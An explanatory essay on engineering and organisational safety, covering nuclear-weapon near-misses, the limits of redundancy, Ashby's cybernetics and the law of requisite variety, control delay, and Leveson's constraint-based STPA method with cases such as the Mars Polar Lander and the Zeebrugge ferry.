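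Sagan found a good number of such incidents. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, later found to be a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Aircraft were starting down the runway when a car raced out from the command centre and signalled to them to stop. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation includes this incident in a list of mishaps that follows Sagan's account wherever sources disagree. Each fighter had only one crew member, the pilot, and Sagan told Racket, in *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, that only the pilot's training and determination kept him from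 using the weapon.

A sensible rule had made the false alarm more convincing. Commanders held no practice alerts at that level of readiness, presumably so that nobody would confuse a drill with a real war. The pilots knew this, so they believed that war had started.

The second case concerns an early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland. American headquarters had three ways to tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it: a direct radio link, a sensor that would signal a nuclear flash, and a B-52 bomber that circled nearby and could relay messages. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the bomber. The crew bailed out before they could report the emergency, and the empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the design of the weapons at that time could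 not rule one out. A nuclear explosion near enough to the base could have cut both radio links and set off the flash sensor. All three channels would then have indicated an attack that had not happened, because of a bomber that was there to prevent such a mistake.

In a third case, nothing broke. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of a test missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. As the missile crisis began, crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but kept this one for an already scheduled test. They launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962, without further orders from Washington. Both the alert and the test programme were going to plan, but nobody had asked how a launch during the alert would look to Moscow.

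Sagan also asked whether the organisations learned from such events. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and reported that a missile would hit Florida within minutes. Seventeen years later, an exercise tape on a live computer system filled the screens at four command centres with a large Soviet attack. The authorities built a separate site for running test tapes only after this second alarm, so they did learn, but slowly. One likely reason for the delay, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation mentions, is that people conceal mishaps to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation.

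Leveson and colleagues point out that both schools can claim these cases. Somebody stopped every false alarm in time, which could be read as evidence of either good luck or strong defences. Which reading is right depends on how likely each incident was to end in disaster, and nobody knows that. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that the chance of surviving 20 mishaps was 82 per cent if each carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and 99.8 per cent if each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance. Sagan's files show that safeguards failed more often than the public knew, but they can't show how many safeguards were left. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the armed forces had had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

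### Why backups can disappoint

High reliability researchers treat redundancy (spare equipment or more than one person on a task) as a way to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. Much of Sagan's case against it starts with common causes, where one fault disables several parts at once. In November 1961 the headquarters of the American bomber force lost every link to the air-defence command and the early-warning radars. All the links ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. They were supposed to follow independent routes, some of them through commercial telephone lines, so their simultaneous failure looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. A bomber near Thule contacted the radar base by radio and reported that all was well. This backup worked because it didn't depend on the relay station.

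In the earlier example of two pumps, a shared cause present on one occasion in 10,000 made a joint failure about 100 times as likely. Adding a third pump of the same kind would reduce the risk by only about one per cent, from roughly 1.01 in 10,000 to 1.00 in 10,000, whereas the risk would fall to one in 1,000,000,000 if failures were independent. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would cut the risk almost in half. After the second device, money spent on finding what the devices have in common will usually do more good than money spent on another copy.

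Redundancy can also hide faults. When one of two devices fails, the other carries on, so staff may not notice the failure. Suppose a backup breaks down about once in ten years and staff test it once a year. It will be out of order, without anyone knowing, for about 5 per cent of the time, so it will fail about one time in 20 when needed. With monthly tests, it will be out of order for about 0.4 per cent of the time. The emergency feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island had such a hidden fault, since nobody discovered the closed valves until the plant needed the water.

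People who back each other up may also become less careful. If two inspectors each catch 90 per cent of defects when working alone, together they should miss only 1 in 100. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65 per cent, they miss about 12 in 100, more than the 10 that one careful inspector would miss. Managers can also take greater risks because they trust a spare. Leveson and colleagues say that this happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Managers were willing to launch in cold weather partly because each joint in the booster rockets had a second rubber seal, but when the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too.

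Sagan later applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites, in a paper discussed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the effect, but not how often it does so at real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that Sagan himself accepted the modest conclusion that operators need to think carefully about the number of guards and that extra guards may still bring a substantial benefit.

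The carriers seem to have avoided the worst of these problems. Their four engine crews work apart, and the many listeners concentrate on the tower, where one mistake could affect every engine. Leveson and colleagues add that redundancy suits this case because it protects against random failures by individual parts or people. It protects much less against design flaws, which every copy shares.

### The exchange of 1994

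Sagan's book led to an exchange in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. La Porte complained that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group into a straw man. He said they had described how some organisations worked and had never offered a general theory that good management could prevent all serious accidents. Perrow welcomed the book as an improvement on his own theory because Sagan paid more attention to group interests and power. An organisation's leaders may have goals that conflict with safety, and may not suffer the consequences of an accident themselves. Sagan also called for more attention to the politics of reliability.

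La Porte was right about the group's early work. The 1987 article on carriers began by conceding that Perrow's idea appeared to be well grounded in both experience and theory, and it presented the carriers as a puzzle. But readers could easily take the list of good practices as general instructions, and Weick and Sutcliffe did base general advice on it. Perrow's point about interests also exposes a weakness in such advice, which tells leaders to put safety first but deals less with leaders who don't want to.

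### When the engineers themselves are wrong

Both schools mostly discuss people who fail to understand what their system is doing. The sociologist John Downer drew attention to what he calls epistemic accidents, in which the system's behaviour contradicts the best engineering knowledge of the day. The engineers have good reasons for their belief, and only the accident shows that it is false.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when a large section of its roof tore off. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing's designers had expected that a crack in the skin would grow until it met a reinforcing strap, then turn aside and open a small flap, letting the air out gently. On this aircraft, many tiny cracks had formed at neighbouring rivets and joined up, and the straps did not stop them. Boeing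 had tested a fuselage section through many thousands of cycles of pressure, but that section was new and the glue between its panels was sound. On the Aloha aircraft, years of salt air and short flights had weakened the glue.

Downer argues that some accidents like this are unavoidable, because no test can reproduce everything that will happen in service. Engineers have to judge which differences between the test and the world matter, and sometimes they judge wrongly. Epistemic accidents don't require interactive complexity or tight coupling, so a fairly simple structure can have one. They should be more common in new kinds of technology, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. Engineers can also learn more from them than from Perrow's normal accidents, because a coincidence of small failures may never recur, while a false belief about metal affects every aircraft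 designed on that belief and can be corrected.

Downer's label is open to dispute, as Perrow's was. Official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage, and Boeing had already warned airlines about the joints. A strict reader might therefore call Flight 243 preventable. Downer could answer that the airline, too, was relying on engineers' belief that the aircraft would fail safely.

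His argument is a serious problem for high reliability research. The listeners on a carrier listen for anything unexpected, so they can only catch errors that look wrong to them. If everyone has learned the same false belief, they share a common cause of failure, however many people are watching. La Porte and Consolini wrote that high reliability organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. That may well be true of landing aircraft, which the Navy has done for decades. Leveson and colleagues doubt it is true of most dangerous systems, especially new ones.

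### How far the evidence decides

The Berkeley group chose its cases for their good records, but a good record can be due to luck. If 100 organisations each had a 5 per cent chance of disaster in any year, about 36 of them would have no disaster in 20 years, purely by luck. A researcher who studied only those 36 might credit their shared habits. Luck is a poor explanation for hundreds of thousands of carrier landings, so the carriers really were good at landing aircraft. But the study doesn't show *which* of their practices made the difference, because the researchers had no carriers with worse records for comparison. The best evidence of a cause is probably the ship that lost two weeks of training, although it is a single case and the researchers judged the extra risk by eye.

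The cases were also narrower than their names suggest. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, notes that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, and that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks. The *Enterprise* had a spotless record of engine settings but ran aground on a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually difficult exercise was partly to blame. Leveson and colleagues add that the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with few consequences. They also dispute that the systems were tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps large gaps between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. If they are right, air traffic control is safe partly because its designers did what Perrow recommended,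 and its record is weak evidence on whether good management can make up for tight coupling.

Perrow's side also has selection problems. Perrow studied accidents, and Sagan looked for near-accidents. Perrow also admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have placed some systems on his chart partly based on how often they had accidents. The chart would then match the accident record by construction. Even so, some industries don't fit the theory. Leveson and colleagues point out that commercial aircraft, which Perrow classed as complex and tightly coupled, have very few accidents, while mining and many manufacturing plants, which he placed lower, have many. They also warn that such comparisons mix different hazards, since a bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials but only the refinery is likely to poison people nearby.

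Comparing plants within one industry avoids part of that problem. Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries and petrochemical plants in a 2001 study and found that more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity adds to risk. But a complex refinery also tends to have more pipes and valves that can leak, and a count of releases doesn't separate ordinary component failures from the baffling interactions that Perrow had in mind. It also doesn't show whether a very well-run complex refinery would do better than a badly run simple one, the comparison that matters most to the dispute.

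The two schools disagree less than their names suggest. The Berkeley researchers reported that carriers still lost a few aircraft, and Perrow never denied that good management lowers the number of accidents. Records can show how low the accident rate has become for frequent operations such as landings, but not for the rarest and worst accidents. Leveson and colleagues cite as evidence against Perrow that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Yet even if the risk had been as high as 1 per cent every year, the chance of no detonation in 60 years would have been 55 per cent.

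## How far can a system be steered by its effects alone?

The sailors who listen for wrong engine settings on a carrier and the operators who watched the gauges at Three Mile Island all relied on feedback. Cyberneticians studied this kind of control in general terms, often with small imaginary machines. They asked how much a person can learn about a system from its behaviour alone, and how well they can steer it.

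### What an observer can learn from outside

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, took the problem of the black box from electrical engineering. An engineer receives a sealed box, applies voltages to its inputs, reads its outputs and tries to deduce what is inside. Sometimes the sealed box was real, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. The engineer can learn about the box only from patterns in the record of what she did to it and what it did next.

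Someone studying a system by its effects hopes that the same input in the same state always has the same result. If it doesn't, she can take more variables into account. Ashby's example is a chemist whose system behaves erratically until he allows for traces of chloride. She can also stop trying to predict each step and look for regular averages.

Ashby argued that if a system seems unpredictable only because part of it is hidden, an observer may be able to predict it by taking its history into account. He imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The behaviour makes no sense to him until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Nobody in the room can see the state of the dog's brain, but the accident predicts the behaviour just as well.

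### Trivial and non-trivial machines

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Illinois laboratory where Ashby later worked, was more pessimistic. In a talk in honour of Luhmann, included in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he called a machine "trivial" if the same input always gives the same output. If a machine has four buttons and four lights, its designer can assign any of the four lights to each button, so there are 4^4 = 256 possible trivial machines. Anyone can find out which one it is by pressing each button once.

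A non-trivial machine also has internal states that change as it works. A retractable pen is a simple example, because the same click extends or retracts the point depending on its position. The designer has fixed every rule of such a machine, but an observer gets different results from the same action. Esposito describes self-learning algorithms as machines of this kind.

Adding four internal states to the machine with four buttons and four lights makes the count much larger. There are now 16 combinations of state and button, and for each one the designer chooses one of four lights and one of four next states. This gives 4^16 × 4^16 = 4^32, or about 1.8 × 10^19 descriptions. Many of these are equivalent because, for example, renaming the states can give up to 24 descriptions of one machine.

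Von Foerster gave much larger figures. He recalled that Ashby built a box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and asked some graduate students to work out its rules overnight. They were still working at six in the morning, "pale and green", and Ashby told them that there were 10^126 possibilities. Von Foerster didn't explain that number, and it doesn't match the direct count. His general formula gives too few machines because it counts the rules for the outputs but not those for the next state.

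People found the box hard to work out. In *Anecdotes* (2013), Stuart Umpleby remembers Ashby's box as having two switches and two lights, and says Ashby himself spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to understand it. Two switches have four possible settings and two lights can show four patterns, so this may well be the same box.

### Can anyone work out such a machine?

Von Foerster claimed that analysing a non-trivial machine is impossible in principle, but in the talk he argued only the weaker point that all the time in the universe would not be enough. He imagined a computer that tested one possible machine every microsecond. At that speed, testing 4^32 descriptions would take about 585,000 years.

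An experimenter can rule out many candidate machines at once. Each press of a button lights one of four lamps, so a well-chosen press can rule out about three quarters of the remaining candidates, and around 30 such presses could in theory single out the right machine. She will need more in practice, because she can't always get the box into the state she wants to test. But a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a machine impossible to identify.

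Decades before von Foerster's talk, the mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about its size. For any record of the machine's behavior, some larger machine would have produced the same record but will behave differently later. This supports von Foerster's claim about what is possible in principle. But Moore also proved that a finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows how many states the machine has, no two states are duplicates, and every state can be reached from every other. The last condition fails if pressing a button blows a fuse, because the experimenter can then never find out what the other buttons would have done.

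Even when an experiment of this kind exists, it can take a very long time. Moore's example was a combination lock. Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. It needs only about 21 states, but there are 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible codes. Someone who tried one every second could need 35,000 years to open it, and until then couldn't tell the lock from a box that does nothing.

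Later work on learning such machines shows how much an experimenter depends on help. In 1987 Dana Angluin described a procedure for identifying a machine with a number of tests that grows only moderately with the machine's size. It requires a way to reset the machine and a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever the learner's guess is wrong. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later removed the need for the reset. The teacher is harder to replace, since a counterexample for the lock would reveal the code. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that, if certain standard encryption methods are secure, no efficient method can learn to predict all such machines from random examples.

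Von Foerster therefore seems to have been right about the worst cases but wrong about his own example, which a patient student with a computer could probably solve. Seeing inside the machine also helps. *Mind and Machine* argues that a non-trivial machine can consist of trivial machines joined together. Someone who opens such a machine will find only predictable parts, but will still have to work out what they do in combination.

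Steering a machine usually takes much less knowledge than identifying it. Von Foerster made a related point with a pocket calculator. If you enter 16 and keep pressing the square-root button, you get 4, 2, about 1.41, about 1.19, and eventually 1. Any other positive number also leads to 1. An observer who sees only the later results can predict the next one very accurately without knowing the operation, which might equally have been a fourth root or a tenth root. Ashby similarly advised scientists to be careful about what they ask. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars really wants to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, not the trajectory of every star.

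### The law of requisite variety

A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat or a driver. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Ashby presented regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator's response determines the column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

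The law assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The number of outcomes then can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For example, if a regulator has 3 responses for 9 disturbances, it must use at least one response for 3 or more disturbances. Those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least 3 outcomes remain.

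Suppose draughts can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 9, and a heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The best policy is to add nothing for the three weakest draughts, 3 degrees for the next three and 6 degrees for the three strongest. The room then ends up 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold, so three outcomes remain. Narrowing this range requires a heater with more settings.

If variety is measured logarithmically, the law is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Ashby stressed that this is a fact about how one can fill in a table, so no new device or material could overturn it.

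Ashby's law of requisite variety gives only a minimum number of outcomes, which the regulator may not be able to reach. In his example table, with 9 disturbances and 3 responses, the minimum is 3 outcomes, but the best possible strategy leaves 5. The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, whether or not they are good. A heater that always leaves the room at 5°C has reduced the variety to one, but the room is still too cold.

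The law does not require every regulator to be as complicated as the thing it regulates, though people sometimes read it that way, because it assumes that different disturbances have different outcomes under the same response. If the owner insulates the room so well that no draught changes its temperature, all nine disturbances have the same outcome and the room needs no heater settings. Ashby extended the law to such cases by showing that if up to *k* disturbances can share an outcome under the same response, the minimum is also divided by *k*. The boiler's safety valve is one example, since opening is the right response to every cause of high pressure. Designers can therefore reduce the variety that a regulator has to handle by changing the system, which is often easier than giving the regulator more responses.

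### Reacting to the disturbance or to the result

In the basic version of Ashby's game, the regulator receives information about a disturbance and responds before the disturbance does any harm. A mouse that runs to its hole when it notices the cat is regulating its safety this way. Such a regulator is cause-controlled, which is different from controlling causes, because the mouse does nothing to prevent cats from turning up. It does need to recognise a cat and know roughly what cats do.

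An error-controlled regulator receives information only about the result. In Ashby's example, the thermostat in a water bath gets no signal that someone is about to put in a cold flask, and can react only once the water has begun to cool. The body likewise produces more red blood cells when it lacks oxygen for a long time, whether the shortage comes from heart disease or from living at high altitude. Error control is very useful to anyone who can't trace causes, because the bath's one sensor covers every disturbance that affects the temperature, including those no designer thought of.

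Control by effects alone can't be perfect. If a room's heater receives no information about draughts and sets itself by the final temperature alone, it would have to respond in the same way to any two draughts that led to the same final temperature. But for any one response, different draughts lead to different temperatures, so two draughts can't lead to the same one. Nine different draughts must therefore lead to nine different temperatures, which means the heater hasn't reduced the variety at all.

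Ashby gave a more intuitive version of the argument. An error-controlled regulator gets information about a disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the result. The better it keeps the result steady, the less information it gets. If it kept the result perfectly steady, it would get no information and would have no basis for choosing its next action.

Real thermostats work because they can correct the temperature repeatedly, responding to small errors before they become large. A heater that stores its last setting can even remove the error caused by a constant draught from an open window. It turns up little by little while the room is too cold, then holds its setting when the temperature is right. But when somebody shuts the window, the room has to become too warm before the heater turns down again.

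In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd later proved a limit on how much observation can help a controller. They measured a controller's success by how much it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. Each bit of information the controller gathers (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question) can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control, which acts without observing the system, could remove. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that this baseline is the best that blind control could achieve from any starting conditions.

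Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of eight slots arranged in a ring. This is three bits of uncertainty, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the controller can only move the marble round by a chosen number of slots, moving it blindly leaves all eight slots equally likely. Now suppose a sensor reports whether the marble is in slots 1 to 4 or slots 5 to 8. The controller moves it four places if it is in slots 5 to 8 and otherwise leaves it alone. The marble is then certain to be in slots 1 to 4, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty, the maximum possible under the theorem.

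The comparison with blind control matters because blind control can be very good. A controller that could tilt the rack so that the marble always rolled into slot 1 would remove all three bits without any sensor. Many constraints, such as the gate at the top of the stairs, work this way.

A single bit can still be worth a lot, since the theorem measures uncertainty and not how much the outcomes matter. At Three Mile Island, one reliable bit about whether the relief valve had closed would probably have saved the reactor.

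### What delay costs

So far the readings have been up to date. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, meaning how far the system is from its target. A regulator corrects a fraction *g* of the error it observes, but its reading is *d* steps old:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Suppose the system was on target until a single disturbance pushed it 10 units off at step 0, and the regulator corrects 80 per cent of the error it observes (*g* = 0.8). The error then develops as follows.

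| Age of reading | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *d* = 1 | 10 | 2.0 | −7.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −3.8 |
| *d* = 2 | 10 | 10 | −6.0 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 |

When the regulator has an up-to-date reading, the error disappears almost at once. When the reading is one step old, the regulator overshoots repeatedly, but the swings die away. When it is two steps old, the same correction makes the swings grow without limit. Someone in a shower with a long pipe overshoots for the same reason when they keep turning the tap because the water hasn't changed yet.

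The largest safe correction depends on the delay. With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *g*, where *g* is the proportion of the observed error that the regulator corrects, so the error shrinks as long as *g* is between 0 and 2. With a delay of one step, *g* has to stay below 1, and with a delay of two steps, below about 0.618. For a delay of *d* steps, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), with the angle in radians. At this limit, the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking. With a delay of ten steps, the regulator must correct less than about 15 per cent of the observed error at each step.

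These limits also show how much a regulator can get wrong about a system and still control it. Someone with up-to-date readings who tries to correct the whole error (*g* = 1) will succeed even if the tap is almost twice as powerful as she thought. If her readings are two steps old, the same attempt fails even when she is right about the tap. Choosing *g* = 0.3 would again let her misjudge the tap's power by that much, but each error would last longer. Whatever the delay, she has to know which way to turn the tap, because if she has that wrong, *g* is negative and every correction makes the error worse.

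In this example the error stays put until the regulator acts. Some errors grow by themselves, as a fire does. Suppose that the error doubles at every step unless something counteracts it:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 2*x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Any *g* between 1 and 3 brings the error under control if the readings are up to date, but no value of *g* does if they are even one step old. With that delay, a *g* of 1 or less is too weak to overcome the doubling, and any larger *g* makes the swings grow.

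A regulator can avoid this problem if it has some information about how the system works. If it stores its last correction and the fact that errors double at each step, it can calculate the present error from the old reading and cancel that instead. An initial error of 10 grows to 20 before the reading arrives, and the correction brings it to zero one step later. However, this depends on errors actually doubling, or nearly so. The same regulator loses control if errors grow by a factor of more than about 2.33 per step, because its corrections are too small, or by less than 1.5, because they are too large.

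### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Roger Conant and Ashby made a much more general claim in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody could control a system well without understanding how it works, and controlling it by its effects would be a poor substitute for knowing the causes.

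Their proof establishes less than the title suggests. They assume that the outcome depends on the state of the system and the regulator's response, and they call a regulator good if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Touchette and Lloyd used.

1. Suppose that, in one and the same state of the system, the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
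2. Always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied.
3. A best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system.
4. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.
5. The response of the simplest best regulator is therefore fixed by the state of the system.

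Conant and Ashby called this fixed relation a model, which is a very weak sense of the word. A safety valve that is closed at low pressure and open at high pressure satisfies it. So does a brick, which does the same thing in every state, if that happens to be best. Neither needs to contain anything that predicts how the boiler will behave.

The proof has other limitations. It lets the response depend directly on the state of the system and leaves out how the regulator gets that information, so it barely addresses regulators that receive only errors or old readings. Steady outcomes score well on its measure of success even if they are bad. The proof also needs the simplicity requirement in step 4, since a regulator that alternated between two equally good responses would perform just as well.

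The mathematician John Wentworth raised several of these objections in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proposed a stronger version. In his set-up, the regulator has to store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, it has to keep everything its observations reveal about the system's state. This is much closer to having a model, but the result applies only to a regulator that has to be ready for many different goals, unlike a thermostat, which has one.

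Engineers have a better-supported theorem for a narrower class of cases. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. If a regulator has to remove the error completely for a certain type of disturbance, and keep doing so when the properties of the system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant draught, the heater's stored setting is enough. For a draught that comes and goes in a regular rhythm, the heater needs something that can produce that rhythm. The regulator therefore needs a model of the disturbance's pattern, but not of every part of the system or of why the window is open.

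The theorems leave room for control with little causal knowledge, but not with none. The person in the shower has to know which way to turn the tap, roughly how much a turn changes the temperature and how long the water takes to arrive. She can learn all of this by experimenting, as long as that is safe.

### When correction comes too late

Feedback relies on errors that people can survive and reverse. Ashby noted that it works well when the states of a system lie on a scale from good to bad. An animal passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, and early discomfort prompts it to drink. A mouse facing a cat has no such scale. If it waits until it feels the claws, it gets accurate information about the danger too late to use it.

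The table above shows two ways a regulator can fail when the system has a fatal limit. Suppose the system is destroyed if the error exceeds 15 in either direction. The regulator with readings two steps old then destroys it at step 6, although the error would have stayed at 10 if the regulator had done nothing. A more cautious correction (*g* = 0.2) avoids this and brings the error below 1 by step 8. But if the fatal limit is 9, no value of *g* can prevent destruction, because the error is already 10 before any correction can begin.

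The usual remedy is to steer by something that changes earlier and can still be reversed. The stoker can use a pressure gauge because pressure rises gradually and he can bring it down. But this requires some knowledge of causes, because somebody has to know that high pressure comes before an explosion. The cancers caused by asbestos, for example, typically appear decades after a worker breathes in the dust, so a factory that adjusted its ventilation according to the number of sick workers would be responding to conditions from decades earlier. Dust can be measured the same day, but nobody had a reason to limit it until they knew it was dangerous.

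An early sign can also stop tracking the harm it stands for, as the pressuriser level did at Three Mile Island.

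## Can safety be designed in without predicting every failure?

When feedback would arrive too late, engineers have to prevent the dangerous state from arising. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has worked on safety since the early 1980s, thinks they can do this without listing everything that might break. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, meaning a limit on what a system may do. For example, two aircraft must never come closer than a set distance, whether a radar fault, a tired controller or a badly planned timetable would have brought them together. She applies this control by constraint to a whole industry as well as to its machines.

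### An accident in which nothing broke

Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes what probably happened.

1. The lander's engines slowed its final descent. Its software had to shut them down immediately after touchdown, because running them on the ground could damage the spacecraft.
2. Very sensitive sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. They also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent.
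3. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody mentioned them in the software requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage.
4. The programmers started it early to spread out the work of the processor.
5. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the investigators' most likely explanation and nobody observed it directly.

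The legs, the sensors and the software all did what their specifications required. More durable sensors would not have saved the lander, nor would a second copy of the software, which would have behaved the same way. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, it can happen without any failures.

However, engineers define failure relative to written requirements. If the requirements had included "ignore the leg sensors until the lander is close to the ground", the same program would have counted as a failed component. Whether a component failed therefore depends partly on how the requirements were written, much as Perrow's categories depend on what an analyst counts as a part. Leveson's distinction is still useful, because engineers could have checked every part of the lander against its specification and found nothing wrong.

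Constraints are harder to write than the aircraft example suggests. Leveson describes an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. The two rules conflict when a train catches fire in a tunnel, and designers have to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

Designers also have to decide how to enforce the rule. Suppose people must be kept from touching a live high-voltage outlet behind a door. An electrician can run the circuit through the door, so that opening it cuts the power. Leveson calls this a passive control. An active control would use a sensor to detect the open door and a computer to switch off the power, and either could fail. The passive control is one of the small, well-shielded causal chains that let people control a larger system. Designers often choose active controls because they are lighter,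 more flexible and work over long distances.

### Control loops from the machine to the legislature

One device can guard an outlet, but keeping aircraft apart takes pilots, controllers, airlines and regulators. Leveson represents such an arrangement as a stack of feedback loops, in which each level sets limits on the level below and receives reports from it. She builds on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1997 described safety as a control problem involving everyone from legislators to machine operators. The table simplifies her general model for a regulated industry.

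| Level | What it must send down | What it must receive back |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, news of accidents |
| Regulator | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties | Accident and incident reports, notices of changes, whistleblowers' complaints |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, money and staff | Risk assessments, status reports, incident reports |
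| Operations managers | Work instructions and procedures | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
| Operators and automatic controllers | Commands to the equipment | Sensor readings |

A similar hierarchy covers equipment design. Manufacturers need to tell operators what conditions they assumed in the design, and operators need to report how the equipment performs.

Rasmussen's analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why he looked beyond the people on the spot. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The port's loading ramp could not reach the ferry's upper vehicle deck at high spring tides, so the crew had filled tanks at the front to lower the bow. The officer who normally stayed on deck until the doors closed had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice.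 The captain believed the doors were closed. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), the people who made decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo and timetable did not know how their choices affected one another.

Rasmussen also argued that safety margins tend to shrink over time in a predictable way. People under pressure to save time and money keep looking for easier ways to work, and most shortcuts cause no accident at first. An organisation that expects its safety margins to shrink can watch for it happening.

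The captain's mistaken belief about the doors is what Leveson calls a faulty process model. A controller's process model represents the present state of the thing it controls, how its variables should relate and how it can change. Leveson holds that every controller needs one, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics of regulation supports. But her requirement is modest for simple devices, since a thermostat's model can consist of little more than the current and target temperatures.

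A process model goes out of date when reports stop, arrive late or leave out a change. In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Dulac and colleagues explain that the province had closed its water-testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so the health minister received no bad reports and thought the water was safer than it was.

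Equipment can also change at different speeds in different places. In 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The fighter pilots could have switched to an older type of radio, but nobody had told them to for these helicopters.

Leveson suggests that organisations deal with delay by delegating decisions to people who get information sooner. This is sensible because correcting a system based on old readings is risky, but in the Zeebrugge case local decisions combined badly. Delegation seems safest when local decision-makers know which limits they must not cross and someone checks whether their decisions are compatible.

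### Applying the method to a hospital risk score

Leveson turned this model into a method for finding hazards, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For example, an imaginary hospital has 500 places in a programme that gives very ill patients extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse. A computer program scores all patients and refers those with high scores to the programme.

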